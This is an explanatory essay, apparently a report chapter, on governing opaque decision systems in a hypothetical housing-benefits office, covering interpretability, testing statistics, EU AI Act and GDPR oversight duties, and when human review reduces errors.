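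Rudin's most general argument is that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. If it matches 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong and nobody can tell which. The argument works against an explanation that is a second, simpler model imitating the first, but less well against a counterfactual, which makes one limited claim that somebody can check. Partial explanations can be true, but they leave out most of the model's workings, all of which are visible in an interpretable model.

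The argument would matter little if readable models were much less accurate. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee took the usual view that complex models are often the most accurate on large modern datasets, which creates a tension between accuracy and interpretability. Rudin says it is a myth that one must be traded for the other, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as ages, incomes and counts of past events. She reports that a model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 items. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped her team find and fix errors in the data, and the most accurate models in the end were simple ones.

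Simplicity also reduces clerical mistakes. If a form has 130 items, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a typing error, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error. With two or three items, only 2 or 3 per cent will. People can also see what a readable model leaves out. The seriousness of the current crime is not an input to COMPAS, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, though they could see it at once in a three-rule model.

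For the benefits office, a modest loss of accuracy might be worth accepting in exchange for a readable model. If caseworkers reverse only 10 per cent of the present system's 1,000 mistaken recommendations, 900 remain. A readable model that made 1,100 such mistakes would leave fewer than 900 if caseworkers reversed more than about 18 per cent of them. Whether visible rules would raise the rate that far depends on how caseworkers behave.

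The best reply to Rudin is that some tasks have no equally accurate interpretable model. An image consists of millions of pixels that mean nothing individually, and a letter's meaning depends on how its words combine. Rudin grants that deep learning has greatly improved computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but she argues that designers can build some forms of it into such models without losing accuracy. She wrote in 2018 that she had not yet met a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. Her observation is less reassuring now that organisations use large language models to read letters and case notes, which no points table can do. An interpretable model can also be unjust, since making a rule that penalises a postcode easy to read does not make it fairer.

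In the housing case, the office should still have asked for a readable model first, because the system's 300 items are structured data, where Rudin's argument is strongest. A supplier who says that no readable model would be good enough can train both kinds on the same files and publish the difference in wrong refusals. For free text, a language model could find the start of the tenancy in the applicant's letter, the caseworker could check the date against the page, and a readable rule could handle the remaining steps. This fails when the text requires judgement, such as whether an applicant's account of leaving a violent partner is credible, because no single line in the letter would confirm or refute a credibility score.

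## Command: deciding whether, when and how a system is used

Command is the authority to decide whether an organisation uses a system, for which tasks, under what conditions and for how long. For example, the director of a benefits office can decide whether a system should score housing claims at all, even if nobody there can explain why it scored an applicant at 0.81. These decisions require evidence about how the system behaves, and another way of doing the work if the director decides against using it.

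### Command, control and oversight

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, which writers on AI policy often treat as the same thing. Control is operational, and people exercise it before or while a system runs, to prevent failures. Its core meaning, from management research, is the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Oversight is either a review of what a system has already done or a function of policy and governance. Its purpose is to find failures, correct them, or give others a reason to prevent future ones.

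Manheim and Homewood do not define command. In their scheme it would mostly fall under oversight, as a governance function. Command deserves a separate name because an auditor can review a system without having the authority to end its use.

| | Meaning | Who has it in the benefits office | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Authority over whether, when and how the office uses the system | The council or the director | Limiting the system to new claims |
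| Control | Power to start, constrain or stop an action | Technical staff, and a caseworker who can hold back a letter | Blocking refusals that no caseworker has signed |
| Oversight | Monitoring and review | Caseworkers and auditors | Comparing refusal rates between districts |

Whether a check counts as control or oversight depends partly on what one includes in the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an inspector who rejects faulty goods at the end of an automated factory line. The inspection is control if the system includes the inspector, and oversight if the system is only the machinery. The same applies to the caseworker who checks recommendations. Stating clearly which errors the caseworker is supposed to catch matters more than which label is used.

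A director who orders a change needs staff or software that can enforce it, and will rarely know a change is needed unless somebody monitors the results. One body can't do all of this. Manheim and Homewood cite research showing that a company board cannot manage control, monitoring and oversight together. A city council that meets once a month has to delegate most of the work and keep the decisions about use for itself.

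### The decisions that make up command

The most basic decision is whether to use the system at all. Refusing is the only command that guarantees an outcome without further action by anyone, because if the office never scores claims, no applicant loses support over a score. The guarantee is narrow, since caseworkers might make just as many mistakes without the system.

If the office does use the system, someone must decide which tasks to give it. Suppose 3,000 of the 20,000 yearly applications score above 0.75. The director could drop the system's recommendation to refuse and send those files to caseworkers who check them against the published rules without seeing the score. The model would be just as opaque, but the 1,000 applications it would have mistakenly recommended refusing would only be delayed, unless a caseworker also made an error and wrongly refused one. At an hour per file, the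 checks would take 3,000 hours a year, which is the work of about two full-time caseworkers at 1,600 hours each.

Command also covers how much discretion staff keep. A director can reduce that discretion without announcing it, for example by letting caseworkers accept a recommendation with one click but requiring a written justification and a supervisor's signature to reject it.

Finally, somebody must be able to suspend the system. FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, an opinion piece about American federal agencies, argues that this authority must exist before deployment and that governance begins with procurement. That seems right, because if the benefits office signs a contract that forbids independent testing or lets the supplier replace the model without notice, it has given up part of its command before the system scores anyone.

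### What a commander needs to know

Armed forces have long expected commanders to answer for equipment they could not build or repair. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* points out that commanders are not expected to understand the physics of bullets and bombs in depth, and argues that they need not write code to command an autonomous weapon either. They need to thoroughly understand how it can fail and under which conditions. With that knowledge, they can limit where it operates, for how long and against what, which may achieve more than an operator's last-minute intervention.

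The director of the benefits office similarly needs to know how often the system is wrong about applicants like those in this city, and whether it wrongly refuses or wrongly approves them. The director also needs to know which groups fare worst under it, how it compares with caseworkers working alone or with a readable points table, what would make these figures out of date, and who would notice. The director can learn most of this from tests and records, without an explanation of any single score.

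It is harder to tell from outside whether the system's reasons are lawful. Test results can show that the office refuses people from one ethnic group more often than people from another in similar circumstances. To find out whether postcode is responsible, somebody has to change the postcodes in test files and see whether the scores change, or examine the model. A director who relies on error rates alone could approve a fairly accurate system that bases its decisions on unlawful reasons.

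### London's argument from medicine

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that tested reliability is enough to justify using systems that nobody can explain. His argument starts from medicine, where doctors have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. According to *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026), London finds that medicine and machine learning both rely on associations, often lack a theory that would justify those associations, and are opaque about how a result comes about. Medicine manages the resulting risks with careful tests, above all randomised controlled trials, which assign treatments to patients by chance. London concludes that equally rigorous tests can justify using machine learning.

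London also argues that explanations can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because their theory implied that removing more tissue would make a recurrence less likely. Clinical trials eventually refuted the theory. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because its doctors can understand it, some patients' illnesses will go undiagnosed.

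London argues that a system should be used only for the specific decisions for which somebody has validated it. He discusses a neural network that ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The ranking was accurate because hospitals gave people with asthma intensive treatment, but a hospital that used it to decide who needed that treatment could have killed them. London's advice is good, but the example slightly weakens his argument, because the dangerous ranking would have scored well in a test on past hospital records. Researchers noticed the problem in a separate, readable model trained on the same data, and inferred that the neural network had learned the same pattern.

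Other philosophers question whether the system's accuracy is the right thing to measure. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend interpretable systems partly because clinicians may prefer them to more accurate black boxes. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that even approximate explanations can make clinicians and AI more accurate as a team. If so, the benefits office should test how accurately its caseworkers decide when using the system, because a more accurate model may not lead to more accurate decisions. Blackman reviewed the medical debate and found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

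Ratti and Zuchowski accept London's comparison but draw a stricter requirement from it. A drug trial produces information about dose, timing, suitable patients and expected results, and without that information the molecule is not a treatment. They propose a similar package for machine learning, covering the conditions in which developers built the system, its measured performance and its intended uses. They also distinguish reliability in the original setting from reliability in a new one. A model that performed well on another city's housing claims has proved reliable only there, and the director needs the package to judge whether the two cities are similar enough.

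The comparison with medicine also holds only if products can fail their tests. According to the figures London uses, about nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved. If the software company picks the test files and the council has already signed the contract, the office is accepting an unexplained product, as medicine does, but without the trials that justify doing so in medicine.

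### What a clean test record proves

Suppose that a supplier runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.000998,

or about 0.1 per cent. This is the upper bound on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence. At any higher rate, more than 95 per cent of such test runs would have included at least one failure. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests cannot show that. In a million uses, a rate of 0.1 per cent means about 1,000 failures.

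Stricter targets soon require many more tests. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), the target for the safety protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was one failure in 10,000 demands. With independent tests, 99 per cent confidence in that figure requires about 46,000 consecutive demands without a failure. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) cites an argument from engineering that 14 clean runs may be enough to show 90 per cent reliability with 90 per cent confidence. The formula above requires 22, so the lower number must depend on extra assumptions, and a buyer should ask what they are.

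The bound is much weaker for small groups. If only 60 of the 3,000 test files belong to applicants under 25, the same calculation limits their failure rate to 4.9 per cent. If young applicants also make up 2 per cent of a million real uses, or 20,000 people, that limit allows about 970 failures among them, nearly as many as the overall limit allows for everybody. The supplier could truthfully advertise a failure rate below 0.1 per cent while the system failed about one young applicant in twenty. The supplier would need about 3,000 tests on young applicants alone to give them the same assurance as the whole population.

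A system that scores housing claims will probably fail some of its tests, and the next task is to estimate how often it fails. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses the standard interval p̂ ± z√(p̂/*n*), where p̂ is the observed failure rate, *n* is the number of tests and *z* is about 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With 100 errors in 2,000 test files, the estimate is 5 per cent, plus or minus about 1 percentage point. For 20,000 applications a year, that means an estimated 800 to 1,200 errors.

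All these figures assume that the tests are independent and that the tester recognises a failure. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) warns that an assessor who sees no failures needs additional evidence to rule out explanations other than reliability. Three thousand files from one district in one month resemble each other, so they give the office less information than 3,000 files from across the city. The standard of correctness may also be wrong. If past caseworkers wrongly refused people with irregular earnings, and the supplier treats those refusals as correct, a system that repeats the mistake passes the test.

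A supplier can also distort the result by testing until the numbers look good and then stopping. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a way to prevent this. Its method keeps a running upper bound on the total probability of failure types not yet seen in testing, and the bound remains statistically valid whenever the tester stops. In the simplest version, the test inputs must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, so the assurance covers real use only if applicants keep arriving from that distribution.

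### Changed conditions and changed models

Conditions often change after a system is tested. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes how a system's performance can decline when new data no longer match the data it was trained on. For example, a benefits office might switch to an application form that records income differently. Wealthier people might move into the district, or a newspaper article might encourage thousands of working families to claim for the first time. Even if the model stayed the same, the old test results would describe a different population from the one it now assesses.

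Opacity makes such changes hard to foresee. Ratti and Zuchowski describe a hypothetical system that learns to recognise COVID-19 from symptoms that become less common as the virus mutates. Doctors could predict the problem if they knew which symptoms the system relied on. This seriously limits London's argument. Tests can establish that an unexplained system is reliable now, but without some idea of what it relies on, nobody can tell which change in the world will make those tests obsolete, so the director has to keep measuring its reliability.

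Retraining the model on recent files is the usual remedy, but it creates new problems. Hatherley cites evidence that additional training data can reduce a model's overall accuracy or its performance for the worst-served group. Two offices that retrain the same product on local files could also score the same applicant differently. Even a good update can cause errors for a while, because staff learn from experience when to rely on a system, and the update makes that experience misleading. In research Hatherley describes, the combined accuracy of people and system fell sharply after an update and recovered only as users adjusted.

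If the software company retrains its model every month, 3,000 clean tests of version 14 prove little about version 15. The office receives only about 1,670 applications a month, so it could not collect 3,000 new test files before the next version arrived. The company could reuse the old files, but if developers repeatedly adjust the model against them, it may pass those files without being reliable on others. The director can refuse updates until someone has tested them, but the office would have to run an ageing model in the meantime. Either choice carries a risk. The director should make that choice, and can do so only if the company discloses each update.

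Even good test results may not settle whether to use a system. Hatherley points out that a system can be more reliable than human experts across a whole population but less reliable for one community or patient group, with no obvious reason to prefer one comparison over the other. If the system does better than caseworkers on average but worse for applicants leaving care homes, someone has to decide whether that is acceptable, however much testing has been done.

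### When stopping costs too much

An organisation can keep the formal power to stop a system but lose the practical ability to do so. Before the benefits office bought its software, 13 caseworkers assessed 20,000 applications a year, spending about an hour on each. The office then dismissed ten of the caseworkers. Now a faulty update doubles mistaken recommendations from about 83 to 167 a month, and the director considers suspending the system.

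The three remaining caseworkers can assess 400 applications a month by hand, but about 1,670 arrive. If the director stopped the system, the backlog would grow by some 1,270 a month and reach 3,800 within a quarter. Stopping it would spare up to 167 households a month a wrongful refusal but make far more wait for rent support, so the director might reasonably leave the faulty system running. The director still has the authority to stop it, but the staff cuts, which the office probably recorded as a saving, have made that authority nearly useless.

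Anderson and Fort discuss people who sit in self-driving cars with a red button that stops the vehicle. These people are "in command" in the sense that they can shut the system down, but Anderson and Fort rate them near the bottom of a scale of participation because they had no part in designing it. The director is in a better position in one respect, because the office can choose to staff differently.

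As a precaution, caseworkers could assess a random 5 per cent of applications by hand, without seeing the score. That is 1,000 files a year, less than one full-time job, and it would keep caseworkers practised. The office could also test the system continually by comparing its recommendations with the caseworkers' findings. A full suspension would require more staff, so the office could arrange help from a neighbouring city, or decide beforehand to pay claims provisionally and check them later. Provisional payments would cost money, but they would protect applicants while the system was off.

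### Orders given in advance

Some systems act too fast for anyone to give orders during use, and others run for so long that a human observer stops paying attention. To address both problems in autonomous weapons, *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive", a document in which a commander authorises a system's future behaviour. A team that includes the commander, lawyers and technical experts first runs simulations at a pace people can follow, slowing down fast operations and speeding up slow ones. The team then writes down which missions the system may perform, under what conditions, with what tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for each part. The system must keep records for later review.

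Devitt models the idea on advance care directives, in which patients state which medical treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide. She warns that ample evidence shows these directives failing to affect the outcomes that matter, because illness changes quickly and few conversations cover what eventually happens. She replies that designers can restrict an autonomous system to a set of functions, and that it will keep to the agreement. This addresses disobedience, but patients' directives also fail because nobody foresaw the situation, and instructions that a machine follows exactly can fail for the same reason.

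The benefits office has an easier task than an army, since nobody is attacking its software. Its directive might read as follows.

- The office uses version 14 only, and only for new claims.
- Caseworkers assess any claim that mentions domestic violence without a score.
- The deputy director suspends the system if a quarterly sample of 250 hand-checked files shows more than 20 errors, when 12 or 13 would be normal.
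- Permission to use the system ends after 12 months unless the council renews it.

The last clause makes continued use depend on a fresh decision, so the system cannot stay in place merely because nobody raised the matter.

A document like this also answers much of Anderson and Fort's complaint that "human in command" is too general to guide a design, because an inspector can check each clause above. Manheim and Homewood recommend recording, for every method of supervision, the risk it addresses, the conditions it depends on, how it can fail and how it will be reviewed. They also want outsiders to review these records, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a safeguard is real or only for show. The most informative check may be a drill in which the office switches the system off for a day to see whether claims still get processed. However, no inspection can show that 20 errors was the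 right limit.

### Command in the AI Act

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes parts of command legal requirements, although it does not treat command as a legal category. These requirements will bind organisations once the high-risk rules apply. Under Article 13, providers must give deployers instructions that set out the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and any changes planned in advance. They must also report performance for specific groups "when appropriate". This is close to the information the director needs, but an error rate for young applicants means little unless the office also knows that it was based on 60 files.

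Article 26 requires the office, as deployer, to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the office has reason to think that even correct use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. But the article does not expressly require the office to keep staff who could do the work by hand, so it may have to stop a system it can't manage without.

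Article 27 requires some deployers, including public bodies, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The assessment must describe how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often. It must also describe whom the system may affect, what harm it could do them, how people will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if that harm occurs. The deployer reports the results to the supervising authority but does not need its approval, and the article does not forbid use when the assessment finds a serious risk.

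Article 26 requires an employer to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, but this requirement gives them no veto and does not itself create a right to consultation. A 2002 EU directive requires consultation on decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially. It covers only undertakings that carry out an economic activity, so the staff of a city benefits office may have to rely on national law. The office would be wise to consult its caseworkers anyway. They might know, for instance, that people living in shelters rarely have an address history, which a supplier's test files could easily miss.

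If the office fulfils all these duties, the applicant has some assurance that an identifiable body chose to score her claim, had the supplier's figures at the time, and put in writing what the system could do to people like her. She has no assurance that the choice was a good one. The council has the authority to accept a system that it knows wrongly recommends refusal in 5 per cent of cases, and to renew its permission every year, so she could still be one of the 1,000.

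## Oversight: what a reviewer needs in order to correct errors

Once the council adopts the scoring system, the caseworker is the last person who can stop a mistaken refusal before it reaches the applicant. The AI Act calls this human oversight. An overseer with an override button and years of experience may still be unable to correct an error, and the right remedy depends on what the overseer lacks.

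### Four conditions, removed one at a time

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be the reduction of risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power:** the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough to recognise a risk and to see which action would reduce it.
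- **Self-control:** the overseer can choose an action and carry it through.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to do what the role requires.

Suppose first that the caseworker lacks only causal power. The caseworker checks the applicant's tenancy and income, sees that she qualifies and clicks "override". But the software sends refusal letters overnight and stores overrides as comments for a quarterly meeting, so the applicant is refused anyway. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option and compare it to a stop button that doesn't work. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes a real case. In 2020 the British exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external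 advisory group, but it had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

A caseworker without epistemic access can stop the letter but has no reason to. This went wrong in the applicant's case, where the caseworker could not tell the recommendation from a correct one. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge for the task, but the caseworker may lack even that if the software company built its product on another firm's language model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examined such an arrangement with staff of an Italian bank. They found that a company in the middle of the supply chain can struggle to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer, which leaves the deployer less able to oversee the result.

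A reviewer can lose self-control without having a weak character. Sterz and colleagues describe a job monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. The caseworker might have the tenancy agreement on the screen and still miss the date on the sixtieth file of the afternoon.

A review task can be designed in a way that leaves too little time to check everything. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops were small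 and collected opinions, so they don't show which approach catches more errors.

Finally, a caseworker with the power, knowledge and concentration to correct errors may also have a monthly target for cutting spending that conflicts with doing so. Sterz and colleagues describe the same conflict in a manager who must both prevent unfair hiring and invite only the best candidates. People who expect to justify their decisions may pay closer attention, but if only overrides require a report, a busy caseworker may let a known mistake stand.

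The four conditions are more useful for diagnosing problems with oversight than for testing whether it is adequate. Sterz and colleagues define causal power and epistemic access partly by the word "sufficient", and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. Any missed error could therefore be explained afterwards by saying that the overseer knew too little. But the conditions can help the office decide whether to spend money on training, which won't help a caseworker whose overrides have no effect, or on a better override button, which won't help one who can't tell which scores are wrong.

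The conditions also affect each other. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together make an overseer morally responsible, so an office that removes one of them also weakens its grounds for blaming the caseworker.

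### Article 14, ability by ability

Article 14(4) of the AI Act lists five abilities that a provider must make possible for overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate". Sterz and colleagues match these abilities to their own conditions roughly as follows.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Condition | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Epistemic access | The caseworker knows that the system often fails on irregular earnings |
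| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Epistemic access and self-control | The caseworker knows that a score of 0.81 can discourage a careful reading of the file |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access | The caseworker knows whether 0.81 is a probability, and of what |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power and self-control | The caseworker can approve the claim despite the score |
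| (e) Intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a safe stop | Causal power and self-control | The caseworker can halt a batch of letters |

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues find it odd that the article singles out this one bias, since tiredness, low motivation and other biases also make people miss errors. They also point out that the list covers understanding the output but never mentions the input. This omission matters in the housing case because a caseworker who doesn't know that the system treats a blank address history as instability cannot recognise the error this causes for people leaving shelters.

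Almost nothing in the article corresponds to fitting intentions. The law deals with what people do rather than what they want, although fines give organisations a motive to comply. A spending target could discourage reviewers from overriding the system while leaving all five abilities intact.

Article 14 requires that effective oversight be possible, not that it succeed. Its first paragraph concerns how providers design and develop a system, and providers aren't present when a caseworker reviews a file. They can supply a clear screen, accurate error rates and a working override, but they can't ensure that the caseworker uses them well. Item (b) shows this limit most clearly, since a person can be aware of automation bias and still give in to it.

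The duty still has substance because, under Article 14(2), oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Sterz and colleagues read the two paragraphs together as setting a minimum threshold: the provider's measures must be capable of achieving that aim. On this reading, a system that gives caseworkers an override but no way to tell when to use it would fall short. Courts will have to decide how high the threshold is.

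Inspectors will have trouble checking compliance with Article 14. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) describes the article as a capability standard and argues that a regulator can observe only the procedure, such as whether the office appointed an overseer and gave training. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, proposes a contract in which the provider pays if oversight fails. He is nearly right about inspection, but he overlooks testing. An inspector could slip files with known errors into the caseworker's queue and count how many the caseworker catches.

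### Draft guidance and draft standards

Official guidance on how to meet Article 14 is still mostly in draft. In May 2026, the Commission opened a consultation on its guidelines for deciding which systems are high-risk, the classification that triggers the duty of oversight. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the draft as stating that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". According to the law firm Arthur Cox, this is because a human reviewer changes neither the system's purpose nor the area in which it is used.

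Bauer reads the draft more narrowly, to mean that a system is not exempt if the human cannot in fact overturn its output. This reading would suggest that a reviewer with real power might take a system out of the high-risk class. The quoted sentence doesn't support this, so the benefits office should assume its system is high-risk however good its caseworkers are.

European standards bodies are drafting a standard on human oversight to support the Act. Once the EU has formally recognised a harmonised standard, systems that follow it are presumed to comply. Germany's standards institute, DIN, published the draft in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and invited comments until 7 October. Its contents list goes beyond the wording of Article 14, with clauses on testing for automation bias as well as awareness of it, on how much time an overseer has to react, on overload, and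 on cases where nobody could intervene in real time. It also distinguishes between reviewing outputs afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously.

ISO/IEC's draft *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) was open for comment until February 2026. Even with a finished standard, a court in a dispute would still have to examine whether the particular oversight arrangement was effective, as Sterz and colleagues note.

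### When a human's involvement counts in law

In data protection law, by contrast, human involvement can determine whether a protection applies at all. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can at least demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

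The word "solely" gives organisations an incentive to add a reviewer. If the caseworker's signature counts as human involvement, the refusal falls outside Article 22. In guidelines finalised in 2018, the European data protection authorities said that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, and that a token gesture isn't enough. These tests closely match causal power and epistemic access.

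The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA (C-634/21), a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. A bank refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led the bank to refuse. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in applicants' legal protection. The agency would escape Article 22 because it had only prepared the decision, and the bank could not explain the score because it generally did not know how the agency had produced it.

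The housing applicant could make much the same argument. If caseworkers nearly always follow the score, the score is arguably the decision, even when a caseworker signs the letter. But the Court gave no percentage, and the rate of agreement is a poor guide on its own. A caseworker who accepts 99 per cent of recommendations may be careless, or may be carefully reviewing a system that is right 99 per cent of the time. Evidence about what the caseworker looked at, and for how long, would help a court more.

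EDPS uses the term "quasi-automation" for cases in which a system's recommendation influences a person's decision. Its briefing disclaims any legal interpretation, but it advises deployers to treat a system as if it were acting on its own when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. That is a sensible default for the benefits office because it would then have to show what its reviewers contribute.

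In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with a more permissive scheme. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. Organisations may make significant decisions this way in most cases if they inform people, let them respond, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records. Ministers can make regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

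The UK has no general equivalent of Article 14. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Until such a law exists, a British applicant's protection depends largely on how regulators and courts interpret "meaningful".

### When review reduces errors

A review can be meaningful in law and still make decisions worse, because overseers also overturn outputs that were right. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong outputs that the overseer catches, and *f* the share of right outputs that the overseer wrongly overrides. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

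*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

The first part is the errors the overseer missed, and the second is the errors the overseer introduced. The total is smaller than *e* only if

*h* · *e* > *f* · (1 − *e*), or equivalently *h*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs and 500 are wrong. An overseer who catches 40 per cent of the wrong ones (*h*) corrects 200 and misses 300. If the same overseer wrongly overrides only 3 per cent of the 9,500 right ones (*f*), that adds 285 errors. The total is now 585, so review has made the results worse. For review to reduce errors when 5 per cent of outputs are wrong, *h* must be more than 19 times *f*, and here it is only about 13 times. A more accurate system is harder for a human to improve on, because the required ratio is higher. At an error rate of 1 per cent, *h* must be more than 99 times *f*.

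Put more simply, review reduces errors if more than half of all overrides are justified. In the example, 200 of the 485 overrides are justified, or 41 per cent. An office can estimate this figure by having someone thoroughly re-examine a sample of overridden files, which takes much less work than re-examining every file. It can't estimate *h* from this sample, however, because the errors that the caseworker missed are among the files nobody overrode.

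Choosing which outputs to review changes the result considerably. In the benefits office, 3,000 applications a year score above 0.75, and the system is wrong about 1,000 of them. That is an error rate of one in three, so *h* needs to be only twice *f*. The same overseer would correct 400 wrongful refusals and wrongly override 60 sound ones, reducing the errors from 1,000 to 660. This assumes that *h* and *f* stay the same in the selected group, but they may not, since those files could be harder to judge. Reviewing only this group also leaves any mistakes among the other 17,000 applications uncorrected.

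The two kinds of error are rarely equally bad. If a missed error does *k* times as much harm as a wrongful override, review is worthwhile when

*k* · *h* · *e* > *f* · (1 − *e*).

Someone might judge that wrongly denying a household rent support is four times as bad as paying a household that doesn't qualify. If all the wrong outputs in the 10,000-output example were such denials, the total harm would be 2,000 units without review and 1,485 with it (300 × 4 + 285), so review would be worthwhile even though it increased the number of errors. But if the outputs are alerts about children at risk, wrongly cancelling a correct alert may be the worse mistake, and the required ratio rises above 19. The value of *k* is a judgement about whose losses matter most, so the council should set it openly rather than leave each caseworker to guess.

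The formula assumes that a justified override produces the right answer. This is always true when there are only two possible answers, since reversing a wrong refusal gives a correct approval. But when the system calculates an amount of money, a caseworker may see that £310 a month is wrong and replace it with another wrong figure. If only 80 per cent of the justified overrides in the example led to the right answer, they would remove 160 errors instead of 200, and the total would be 625. The formula also doesn't count the caseworker's time or delays to applicants.

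### What opacity does to the reviewer

*h* and *f* depend both on how well the overseer can tell wrong outputs from right ones (sensitivity) and on how readily the overseer intervenes (response bias). Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) separate the two in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people recognise a faint signal among noise. Here the signal is an inaccurate or unfair output.

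In the simplest version of the theory, each file leaves the caseworker with some degree of suspicion. Suspicion varies from file to file along a bell curve, and the curve for wrong outputs lies further to the right than the curve for right ones. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. Response bias is the cut-off above which the caseworker overrides. If both curves are equally wide,

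*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the overseer who caught 40 per cent and wrongly overrode 3 per cent, *d′* is −0.25 − (−1.88), or about 1.63. The table shows what happens to the 10,000 outputs if that overseer's sensitivity stays the same and only the cut-off moves.

| Cut-off | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs overridden | Errors missed | Errors introduced | Total errors |
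|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (suspicious) | 60% | 8.5% | 200 | 805 | 1,005 |
| As in the example | 40% | 3% | 300 | 285 | 585 |
| High (best possible) | 16% | 0.4% | 420 | 41 | 461 |
| Never overrides | 0% | 0% | 500 | 0 | 500 |

Telling staff to be more vigilant would move the overseer towards the first row, leaving roughly twice as many errors as the system makes alone. Under this model, the overseer does best by stepping in only when very sure, but even that removes just 39 of the 500 errors. If the system were wrong in only 1 per cent of cases, the best cut-off would remove about one error in 100. Real caseworkers won't fit the curves exactly, but the comparison shows why an office should find out whether its overseers lack sensitivity or are using the wrong cut-off before trying to correct them.

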